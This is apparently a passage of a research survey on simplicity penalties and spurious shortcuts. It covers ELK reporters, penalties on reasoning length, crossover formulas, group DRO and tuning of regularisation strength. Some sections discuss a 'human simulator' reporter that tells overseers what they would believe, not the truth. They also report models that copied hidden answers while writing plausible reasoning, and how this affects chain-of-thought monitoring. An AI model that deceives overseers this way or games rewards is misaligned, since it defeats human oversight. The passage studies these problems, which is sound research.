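The two reporters disagree when the camera footage is misleading. In this report's terms, the direct translator is the general rule, and the human simulator is a shortcut that relies on a spurious feature, human belief. Human belief matches the truth in every training example, so the two reporters have the same training loss, and a penalty of any positive strength would decide between them. But if people sometimes make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes. The penalty must then favour the translator by enough to outweigh the simulator's better fit.

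Christiano and colleagues ask which penalties would favour the translator. They represent what the predictor and the person each know as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Inference means working out the likely values of the unseen variables from the known ones.

A complexity penalty favors the translator over the human simulator only if the translator has the shorter description. With a simple predictor it may, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world, while the translator only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. But the length of the translation depends on the predictor, while the length of the human model is fixed. If the predictor represents the vault in terms of atoms or fields, specifying which arrangements count as a person in the room may take a very long description. As predictors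 become larger and less like human thought, translation could eventually take more bits than simulation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that the physics example isn't realistic, but suggests that other mismatches could have the same effect.

This counterexample is another case of language dependence. The translator is in effect a dictionary between two languages, and its length is the kind of constant whose size the invariance theorem does not specify.

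A penalty on computing time is meant to favor the translator over the simulator. The simulator must run inference over the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. Lookup could still be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables. But a larger predictor also does more inference that the translator can reuse, so the translator might keep its advantage as models grow.

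The counterexample here is a training set with only easy questions. If the simulator can do all the necessary inference exactly, its running time is fixed, and a large enough predictor will again make translation slower. Some problems, such as decrypting a coded message, are too hard for exact inference, but both reporters might fail at them equally, which would give the translator no advantage. The designer would need questions that the translator can answer quickly and the simulator can't. Switching to the translator would also have to save more time than any other way of speeding up the simulator. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out such a dataset, and they consider penalizing computing time considerably more hopeful than penalizing complexity.

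"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers a penalty for reading variables that the predictor computes late. This can favor the translator, which can stop once the predictor has settled whether the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait for the predicted footage, which comes last. But a thief might first tamper with the camera and steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point finishes sooner than the honest one, so the penalty favors it.

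Another proposal penalises reporters that would work with many different predictors. The simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor, while a translation fits just one. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check takes few bits if the predictor has a short description, which even an enormous predictor can have, for example if it applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms. Direct translation would still be long and slow for such a predictor.

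The authors reasoned about imagined cases and did no experiments. They look for training methods that work in the worst case, so a single possible world in which a penalty fails counts as a counterexample. The counterexamples show that none of these penalties is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that the penalties would usually fail. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

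### The 2022 prize proposals

The Alignment Research Center invited proposals in January and February 2022 and reported the outcome in *ELK prize results*. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to deal with every counterexample published so far. The organisers then described a new counterexample to each of the main prize-winning ideas, several of which rely on a measure of simplicity.

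One idea was to penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, for example, a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace. The translator's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, while the simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But the penalty needs a measure of how similar two states of the predictor are. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the honest reporter's answers would be the ones that change abruptly. The Dirichlet energy has the same weakness when the rule concerns symbols.

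Another idea was to compress the predictor's state as far as possible while keeping enough information to answer questions, in the hope of retaining the facts about the vault but not the details of the footage. But the shortest version might come from simulating the person first and storing only that person's beliefs, which discards everything a person wouldn't notice. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that this could be done with a realistic amount of computation, so the compression penalty at least makes the shortcut harder.

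A third group of entrants proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly complex predictors, and penalising only the difference between each reporter and the one before. For a simple predictor, direct translation may well be the simplest method, and each small update might then preserve it. This would fail if a predictor acquired a completely new way of representing the world. The translator would need a new section to cover it, and adding a human simulator for that part could take fewer bits.

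### Penalties on the length of written reasoning

The number of tokens a language model writes before answering is a rough measure of its computing time. Developers penalise this length mainly to reduce costs, but the penalties also work as a test of whether faster solutions are better ones. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three methods, all of which use trial and error with a reward for correct answers:

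- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed number of tokens. Responses that are already below the limit face no further pressure.
- LCPO states a target length b in the prompt and gives a reward of correct − α·|b − length|, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem. The reward is correct + β·s, where s = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest). For wrong answers, a positive s becomes zero.

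With GLP, three correct answers of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens have s values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the model copied a cue to produce the 200-token answer and solved the problem to produce the 1,000-token answer, the copied answer gets β more reward. ThinkPrune gives both answers the same reward unless the longer one exceeds the token limit. LCPO penalises responses that are too short as harshly as those that are too long, so it doesn't consistently favour the quicker method.

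Text length may also be a poor measure of how much reasoning a model needs. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) start from the idea in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the task, but they found that the length of the written reasoning didn't reveal which a model was doing. Some of their models learned to copy an answer disguised as a problem number and still wrote plausible working. A length penalty could shorten that working without removing the shortcut.

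Longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect against shortcuts either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that on regression tasks with spurious features, models that reasoned longer moved from sensible initial assumptions to plausible but wrong features. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. On such tasks, a moderate penalty on reasoning length might reduce reliance on a spurious feature.

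Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition maths problems, then tested them with misleading cues. They added a sentence to some medical questions, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", where A was wrong. In other tests, the input indicated what the user wanted to hear. A separate model then read the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer.

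The influence of the cues remained about as easy to detect after most of the length training, even when the reasoning was much shorter. Detection became harder under very heavy compression, and how much harder depended more on the proportion of the reasoning that training had removed than on the length that remained. This result is not very surprising, since a model may need only one sentence to admit that a cue mattered. The result concerns whether a model reveals its reliance on a cue, not how often it relies on one.

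Another test in the same paper is more directly relevant to rules. The researchers showed other models a model's reasoning about one case and asked them to predict its answer to a similar case. After length training, the reasoning was less useful for these predictions in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. On a diabetes task, one of the original models followed an almost exact rule, predicting diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After LCPO training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients with diabetic glucose, about half of those for patients with prediabetic glucose, and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its written reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

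The effect went the other way on some tasks. In a task of predicting whether breast cancer would return, one model's consistency rose from 84% to between 90% and 95% after length training. Shorter reasoning can therefore go with either a more definite rule or a less definite one.

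## When the data make the shortcut more expensive than the rule

Even people who agree on how to count bits need to know something about the data to tell which solution takes fewer. If the data include enough polar bears, for example, correcting the mistakes of "white means swan" takes more bits than a longer rule based on shape would add. Marty and colleagues derive the dataset size at which the ranking of two such solutions reverses.

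### Model bits plus excess bits per example

For a model p and N training examples from one source, the expected total description length is

L(p) + N · [H + D(p)]

L(p) is the length of the model's description. H is the number of bits an average answer takes even with the best possible predictions, so it measures how unpredictable the answers are. D(p) is the excess, the extra bits per example that this model's predictions take beyond that minimum. H is the same for every model, so the best model minimises

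L(p) + N · D(p)

Suppose a shortcut S has a shorter description than the rule R but a larger excess. Setting the two totals equal gives the crossover:

N = (L_R − L_S)/(D_S − D_R)

The rule's extra length is counted once, while its better predictions save bits on every example. The shortcut therefore has the lower total description length only until the dataset is large enough for those savings to exceed the rule's extra length.

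The number of examples needed rises steeply as exceptions to the shortcut become rarer. The table below assumes that the rule always answers a yes-or-no question correctly and is 1,800 bits longer than the shortcut.

| How often the shortcut is right | Excess bits per example | Examples before the rule wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0.81 | 2,200 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3,800 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 22,000 |
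| 99.9% | 0.011 | 158,000 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

The last row describes the digit collages of Shah and colleagues, where the simple feature correctly classified every training image. In the other cases, a designer can collect more examples or more varied ones. Photographs of ducks in fields, for example, increase the shortcut's excess, so the rule becomes the better choice after fewer examples.

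More data can also be harmful, because the general rule isn't always the best predictor in-distribution. A model might recognise where each example came from and apply patterns that hold only there, as the pneumonia detector did when it identified the hospital from a metal token. Such an environment-specific model takes many bits to describe. It uses every available cue, so it can predict better than the general rule on the training source but may fail at a new hospital.

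An invented case shows all three solutions together:

| Solution | Model bits | Excess bits per example | Total at N = 1,000 | Total at N = 36,000 | Total at N = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | 200 | 0.3 | 500 | 11,000 | 300,200 |
| General rule | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 3,800 | 52,000 |
| Environment-specific model | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The rule's total falls below the shortcut's after 1,800/0.25, or 7,200, examples. The environment-specific model's total falls below the rule's after 18,000/0.05, or 360,000. The rule therefore has the lowest total only between these two points. Marty and colleagues point out that a limit on the amount of data can act as regularisation, because it keeps the environment-specific model's total above the rule's.

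There may be no dataset size at which the rule has the lowest total. If the rule in this example took more than 16,700 bits, the shortcut would have the lowest total up to 66,000 examples, and the environment-specific model would have it from then on. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions available with less data, because it reduces the bits that later training must add, but they don't test this.

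### Adding a penalty strength

In this total, a bit of model counts exactly as much as a bit of correction. A designer who tunes the penalty on model bits is changing the exchange rate between the two. A simple extension, which is not in the paper by Marty and colleagues, is to multiply the model bits by a strength β:

β · L(p) + N · D(p)

Both ends of the window then move in proportion to β, so the rule in the invented case wins when N is between 7,200β and 360,000β. For a given dataset, this becomes a range of β:

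| Training examples | The rule wins for β between |
| --- | --- |
| 3,600 | 0.01 and 0.5 |
| 36,000 | 0.1 and 5 |
| 3,600,000 | 10 and 500 |

With 36,000 examples, a β below 0.1 selects the environment-specific model and a β above 5 selects the shortcut. The neutral value of 1 works at this size, but it is too strong for 3,600 examples and too weak for 3.6 million, so no single β works for both of those sizes.

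Dividing the objective by N turns it into the average loss plus λ times the model bits, with λ = β/N. The rule then wins for λ between 1/360,000 and 1/7,200, whatever the size of the dataset. But the fixed prior in the first section corresponds to a fixed β, so λ falls in proportion to 1/N and eventually drops below this range, where the environment-specific model wins. That result is consistent with Bayesian reasoning, because the environment-specific model is the best predictor for the training source. A designer who cares about other sources has a reason to keep λ higher than the prior implies.

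These limits assume the three solutions are the only candidates. When β is below 1, storing an answer in the model adds less to the objective than correcting the prediction afterwards, so a learner that can memorise would also store the cases its rule gets wrong.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the crossover formula on images of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether a digit was at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments, and the link between colour and answer in one environment was the reverse of the link in the other. They ran two versions of the task:

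- In the colour version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone was right 75% of the time. The formula predicts that a learner will use colour when data are scarce and shape when they are plentiful.
- In the watermark version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right 85% of the time. The environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. But a pattern in the last column of pixels identified the environment, and the environment and colour together gave the answer exactly. Each environment had 50 patterns, so the network had to memorise 100 of them to use this cue. The formula predicts that shape will win first and the watermark later.

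To apply the formula, the researchers estimated the description length of each solution by prequential coding. This method sends the answers in blocks and predicts each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. Early predictions are poor, so they take more bits than the fully trained network would need. The sum of these extra bits is the estimated length of the model. For example, if a network takes 0.9 bits more than its final level on each of the first 100 answers, and 0.4 bits more on each of the next 400, the estimate is 90 + 160 = 250 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The researchers measured each feature separately by scrambling all the others.

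They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes and scrambled the features one at a time in the test images to see which one each network relied on. In the watermark version, reliance on shape rose with dataset size, peaked at intermediate sizes, and then fell as the networks came to rely on the watermarks. The researchers also varied the noise in the features and the number of watermark patterns. Across all these settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

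That is a strong result for such a simple formula, but the prediction is not fully independent of the networks' behavior. The estimate of model length comes from the learning curves of the same kind of network, so a feature that needs many examples automatically counts as complex. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one a network will use when they compete, but not that a measure of simplicity that doesn't rely on learning curves, such as program length, would predict this equally well.

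The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because the method requires retraining from scratch at many dataset sizes. They shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the formula predicts an abrupt switch because it considers only solutions that use entirely separate features. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in real tasks overlap and interact, and that a learner may blend them.

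Weight decay stayed at 0.0001 throughout, so the experiment says nothing about β. The nearest thing to a test of penalty strength comes from Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, a preprint from Clevix, the company behind the measurements of grokking delays in an earlier section. They put a coloured border around CIFAR-10 photographs, matched it to the right class 95% of the time, and tested the networks on photographs without borders:

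| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 58% to 69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 55% to 58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 26% to 44% |

Accuracy was lower with more weight decay, as one would expect if too strong a penalty favours the shortcut, though part of the drop may reflect a worse fit overall. The results don't agree well with the paper's theory, in which shortcuts persist under weak decay and moderate decay removes them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the shortcut or the real features need larger weights. Its other experiment, which fixed weight decay at 0.1, is easier to interpret. Accuracy without borders was 78.2% when the border matched half the time, 58.5% when it matched 95% of the time, and 10.2%, or chance, when it always matched.

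### Memorised urns and general counting

The watermark version has a counterpart in language-model architectures. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to predict the next ball in a sequence drawn from an urn. All the training sequences came from a fixed set of urns. A network can memorise these urns and identify which one is in use, or it can count the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but worse ones on new urns.

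The researchers compared each network's predictions with those of an ideal memoriser and an ideal counter. Networks behaved like the memoriser when trained on few urns and like the counter when trained on many. With an intermediate number of urns, they first behaved like the counter, then switched to memorising as training continued. Longer training meant seeing more sequences, so the number of training steps served as N.

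Adding urns postponed the change to memorising, and the delay grew faster than the number of urns. The crossover formula may explain this. More urns take more bits to store, which increases the numerator. They probably also shrink the denominator, because a large set covers nearly every possible mixture of balls, so knowing the exact set is less useful. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the trade-off between loss and complexity with three free parameters, and report that the model predicts the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. They report similar results for linear regression and a classification task.

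### Training on the worst group

A designer can also penalize the shortcut more heavily without collecting new data, by giving its errors more weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) is the classic demonstration. Its networks are old, but few experiments show as clearly that the same penalty can have opposite effects under two objectives.

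They created Waterbirds, the collection of bird photographs used as an example since the first section. Only 56 of its 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the answer and gender as the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of its 162,770 training examples.

Each combination of answer and spurious feature forms a group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

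max over groups g of (average loss in g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weight of groups with a high loss, then updates the network on the reweighted loss. These are the worst-group accuracies on test photographs:

| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Standard L2 (λ = 0.0001) | 60.0% | 76.9% |
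| Waterbirds | Strong L2 (λ = 1) | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard L2 (λ = 0.0001) | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 (λ = 0.1) | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the standard penalty, the networks fitted nearly every training example in every group, partly by memorising. The loss was then near zero everywhere, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. With the strong penalty, the networks could not fit every example, and the training objective determined which ones they got wrong.

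Errors on the rare group mattered least under ordinary training, because misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land adds only 1.2 percentage points to the average error. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% even in training, while average accuracy on test photographs was still 95.7%. The same 56 errors would make up the entire objective under group DRO.

In the first section, the upper limit on λ was the background detector's extra loss divided by the rule's extra complexity. If the detector failed only on those 56 photographs, group DRO would multiply that extra loss by up to 4,795/56, or about 86. A λ too strong for ordinary training could then be acceptable for group DRO.

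Strong L2 regularization doesn't always help, even with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues found no benefit for BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" often accompany a contradiction. Early stopping did work, with a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% for ordinary training.

Small groups also remain easier to overfit. On Waterbirds with strong L2 regularization, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. The researchers compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

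### When the rule needs more memorising than the shortcut

A simpler approach than group DRO is to divide each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all groups count equally. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that this stops working as networks grow. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to above 60% for the largest ones, although average error fell.

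They explain this with a linear model that has one core feature, one spurious feature and many inputs of pure noise, which it can use to memorise individual examples. The core feature is the noisier of the two, so a model that relies on it also has to memorise some examples. They prove bounds of this form on the squared weights needed to fit all the training data:

- using the spurious feature: at most a + b · n_min
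- using the core feature: at least c · n

Here n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number for which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label, and a, b and c are constants. A preference for small weights then favours whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorise.

Suppose the core feature points the wrong way in 16% of 3,000 examples, and the spurious feature does so in 10%. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise at least 480 examples, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only 300. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions raises these figures to 4,800 and 3,000, so the shortcut still requires less memorisation. In the crossover formula, the rule then has both the larger excess and the longer description, so the shortcut is preferred at every N.

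The mixture of examples therefore has to change. If the spurious feature is wrong for half the examples, a model that uses it has to memorise 1,500 of them, and a preference for simplicity clearly favours the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues produced such a mixture by discarding examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest. This left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds (about 220 photographs). A large network trained on the reduced CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on the full dataset. Its average error was also slightly lower.

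Reweighting can't achieve this in a large linear model, because once the model can fit every example, training leads towards the same classifier whatever weights the examples have. Discarding examples removes the majority cases that a model using the core feature would have to memorise. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites later theory by Chaudhuri and others that also supports discarding data.

Another remedy is to make memorising harder. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, limited the size of each example's gradient and added random noise to every update, a technique developed to protect private data. This kept any single example from affecting the network's weights much. Each group's training and test accuracy became similar, and counting rare groups more heavily in training improved their test accuracy on CelebA. This agrees with the 2019 result that changing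 the objective helps only when something prevents the network from memorising the exceptions.

### Rare exceptions and unknown groups

Recent work has concentrated on the cases where exceptions are very rare or nobody has labelled the groups. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, added a different kind of penalty to group DRO. They measure how a network's internal code differs between, say, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and penalise the final layer for relying on that difference. The penalty has its own strength to tune, but it targets a known spurious feature instead of complexity in general. They compared methods on coloured digits while making the link between colour and answer stronger:

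| Strength of the colour cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Resampling to balance groups | Method of Park and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 30.9% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| 95% | 10.1% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 38.7% | 45.4% | 56.0% |

All the methods that use group labels did much better than ordinary training up to 95%, but they all got worse at 99%. Reweighting can make a few exceptions count for more without making them more varied. When the researchers left one group out of the training data, group DRO reached 44.1% on the worst group and their own method reached 59.6%.

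Progress on the older benchmarks is harder to judge, because tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Park and colleagues report 91.2% for their method on Waterbirds and list group DRO at 78.6%, a figure from earlier work. But Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% with group DRO in 2019, after a wider search over penalty strength, stopping time and the adjustment for group size. Ordinary training scored 63.7% in Sagawa's search and 69.1% in Park's list, so group DRO's advantage was about 28 points in the first and 10 in the second.

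All of this requires someone to identify the spurious feature, and group DRO also requires a group label for every training example. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that expecting such knowledge is often unrealistic, because a real problem may have many spurious features. Several methods therefore try to find the exceptions automatically. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) marks suspected exceptions and retrains with more weight on them, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. It marked about twice as many photographs as there were real exceptions, apparently without losing much of the gain. These results come from a single run on one dataset.

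A common way to find exceptions is to look for examples with a high loss, but wrongly labelled examples have a high loss too. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that these errors can contaminate the retraining. They weight the training examples by comparing them with a small reference set that has group labels, so the method still needs some human knowledge of the shortcut. Giving every group equal weight isn't necessarily best either. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), the weights that gave the best worst-group results were not equal across groups, and they varied widely between examples in the same group.

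## Why validation data do not reveal the right penalty strength

Group DRO and the other remedies above still require choosing a penalty strength. The usual method is to train with several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data, examples set aside from the training source. This works well against memorisation, because stored answers don't help with new examples. It also works against a spurious feature that often fails within the source, because a background detector that is right 90% of the time will have a higher validation error than a bird recogniser that is right 99% of the time.

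Validation data from the source cannot help set the penalty strength when the spurious feature always predicts the label there, as in the digit collages of Shah and colleagues. They can also favour the wrong solution when cues found only in the source predict better than the general rule. In the previous section's invented case, the environment-specific model also predicts new examples from the same source best, so a designer who tunes β on them will choose a value low enough to select that model.

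### Ridge regression with two features

A penalty can make a model rely partly on a spurious feature even when the general rule is the best predictor in the source. Ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, is simple enough to show this exactly.

Let the label equal a core feature x, and let a spurious feature y have a correlation of 0.9 with x. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited data, ridge regression minimises the average of (x − w_x·x − w_y·y)² plus λ(w_x² + w_y²). Setting the two slopes to zero gives

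(1 + λ)·w_x + 0.9·w_y = 1

0.9·w_x + (1 + λ)·w_y = 0.9

and the solution is

w_x = (0.19 + λ)/((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

w_y = 0.9λ/((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

| λ | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Squared error, correlation still 0.9 | Squared error, features uncorrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
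| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The penalty moves weight to the spurious feature because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. At λ = 0.1 the sum is 0.58, compared with 1 for the correct solution. This reduces in-distribution accuracy very little. If the correlation disappears, the error is more than eight times as large.

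The spurious weight peaks at about λ = 0.44. Beyond that, both weights shrink towards zero, but the spurious feature's share of the total weight keeps rising.

In this noiseless case, a designer using validation data would correctly choose λ = 0. With noisy labels and limited data, some penalty usually lowers the validation error, which gives the designer a reason to accept the reliance that comes with the penalty.

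### Reliance at the λ that validation prefers

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that this happens in a more general model. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, with d numbers in each, and the label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part with an unrelated one and compute C, the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For a photograph of a boat on blue water, this amounts to replacing the boat with a truck and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat". In the two-feature example, C equals 0.9·w_y.

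Without a penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise. For λ above zero, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- there are more training examples than input numbers (n > 2d);
- the core features are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1;
- n is large enough compared with 2d, by an amount that depends on the noise and on how strongly the features are correlated.

Under these assumptions, the in-distribution loss first falls as λ increases from zero. The λ that minimises this loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising.

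The last assumption requires a lot of data. If each core feature has a spurious partner with a correlation of 0.9, and the noise variance is 1, the stated condition requires about 4,200 examples for each number in the input, while CIFAR-10 has about 17. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments show the same pattern on ordinary data. On simulated data and on coloured handwritten digits, the test loss was still falling at λ near 0.1 while C was rising. C peaked at a λ of about 1 for the simulated data and about 10 for the digits.

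Bombari and Mondelli also connect C with the simplicity of the spurious feature. They call a feature simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a background whose pixels change together. On CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, they made the backgrounds less simple by spreading this variation more evenly. Simpler backgrounds led to higher C and lower in-distribution loss at the same λ, so reliance on the background looked like an improvement on validation data.

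The theorem doesn't show that a smaller λ would work better out of distribution. The two-feature example makes the difference clear once the labels have noise of variance σ². The sum and the difference of the two features are uncorrelated, so the expected error splits into one part for each. If the relevant combination has variance s in training and t in testing, and chance variation in the inputs is small enough to ignore, that part is

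t·[λ²/2 + s·σ²/n]/(s + λ)²

The first term in the brackets comes from shrinking the weights and the second from fitting noise. The slope of this expression is proportional to λ/2 − σ²/n, so the best λ is 2σ²/n whatever s and t are. Changing the correlation in the test data changes t but not the best λ. With σ² = 1 and 20 examples:

| λ | Average weight on spurious feature | Error beyond the noise, correlation still 0.9 | Error beyond the noise, features uncorrelated |
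| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.076 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.073 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.077 | 0.30 |

Without a penalty, the spurious weight averages zero across training runs, but in any one run it is typically about 0.5 above or below zero. The penalty replaces this erratic reliance with a smaller, systematic one. In this symmetrical example, the λ that performs best on validation data is therefore also the best for the shifted data, even though C is rising.

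The table also shows that validation error is a poor measure of reliance on shortcuts. Between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, the average spurious weight nearly doubles, while the total validation error, including the noise, changes by less than half a percent.

### When the best λ differs out of distribution

The best λ changes if the relation between the features and the label changes. For example, with one feature of variance 1 and unlimited training data in which the best weight is 1, ridge regression returns a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and validation on data from the same source chooses λ = 0. If the best weight in a new source is 0.8, the right λ is 0.25. If it is 1.25, the right λ is −0.2, which rewards large weights instead of penalising them. Data from the old source cannot determine which λ the new source needs, however much there is.

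Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, work out when the best λ is positive or negative for ridge regression with many features. If there are more examples than features and only the inputs change between training and test, the best λ remains positive. It can be negative if there are more features than examples, or if the relationship between the features and the label changes. The sign depends on how the true weights line up with the directions in which the training and test inputs vary most.

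They also show that if λ is always set to the best value for the new source, a higher ratio of examples to features never increases the expected error there. This guarantee can fail when λ is badly chosen, so a designer who collects more data but cannot tune λ for the new source may do worse.

Neural networks add another difficulty, because λ = 0 doesn't mean that there is no penalty. Bombari and Mondelli study a random-features model, a network with one very wide hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, so that only the output weights learn. They prove that its predictions approach those of ridge regression with strength

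λ′ = (2d/n)·R + c·λ

where R compares the curved part of the activation function with its straight part, and c becomes smaller as the layer widens. Even at λ = 0, the first term is positive. For 2,000 examples and 800 input numbers, λ′ is about 0.05 with tanh units and about 0.005 with a nearly straight activation function. As the theory predicts, reliance on the spurious part at λ = 0 was clearly positive with tanh and close to zero with the other function.

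A trained two-layer ReLU network also relied on the spurious feature when λ was near zero, both on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't cover networks with trained hidden weights, but this result is consistent with the evidence that networks already tend to learn simple functions.

### Choosing λ with data from several sources

A natural remedy is to validate on data in which the shortcut fails, because ordinary validation scores can miss differences in how models behave. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training. They scored nearly the same on data like the training data, but their behaviour on altered images varied. The published version reports similar problems in medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.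 If changing the seed can alter behaviour without altering the validation score, changing the penalty strength λ probably can too.

In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ways of choosing training settings when the data come from several sources, or domains. For each method and test domain, they trained networks with 20 random combinations of settings, then chose one combination by each of three criteria. The whole study took 45,900 networks. These are the test accuracies for ordinary training:

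| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits | Average over seven datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out examples from all training domains | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Whole training domains, each held out in turn | 34.2% | 63.8% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 68.9% |

In the coloured digits, each domain has a different link between colour and answer. Validating on whole held-out domains gave a result worse than guessing, presumably because those domains were no more like the test domain than the others were.

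The effect was larger for invariant risk minimisation, which tries to keep only features whose link to the answer is the same in every domain. On the coloured digits, its accuracy was 70.2% when examples from the test domain guided the choice of settings, but 51.8% when held-out examples from the training domains did, so ordinary validation failed to pick good settings that existed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing such settings "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model", because it too requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. In the later conference version, they compare fourteen methods and find none that beats ordinary training by more than one point on average under equal conditions.

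*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) also criticizes validating on the training domains, where spurious features are often more predictive than the features that hold everywhere. It recommends labelling a few examples from the test domain, on the grounds that nobody should deploy a model without checking it there. This is sensible when the new domain is known and accessible, but it means using more than the training data to choose λ.

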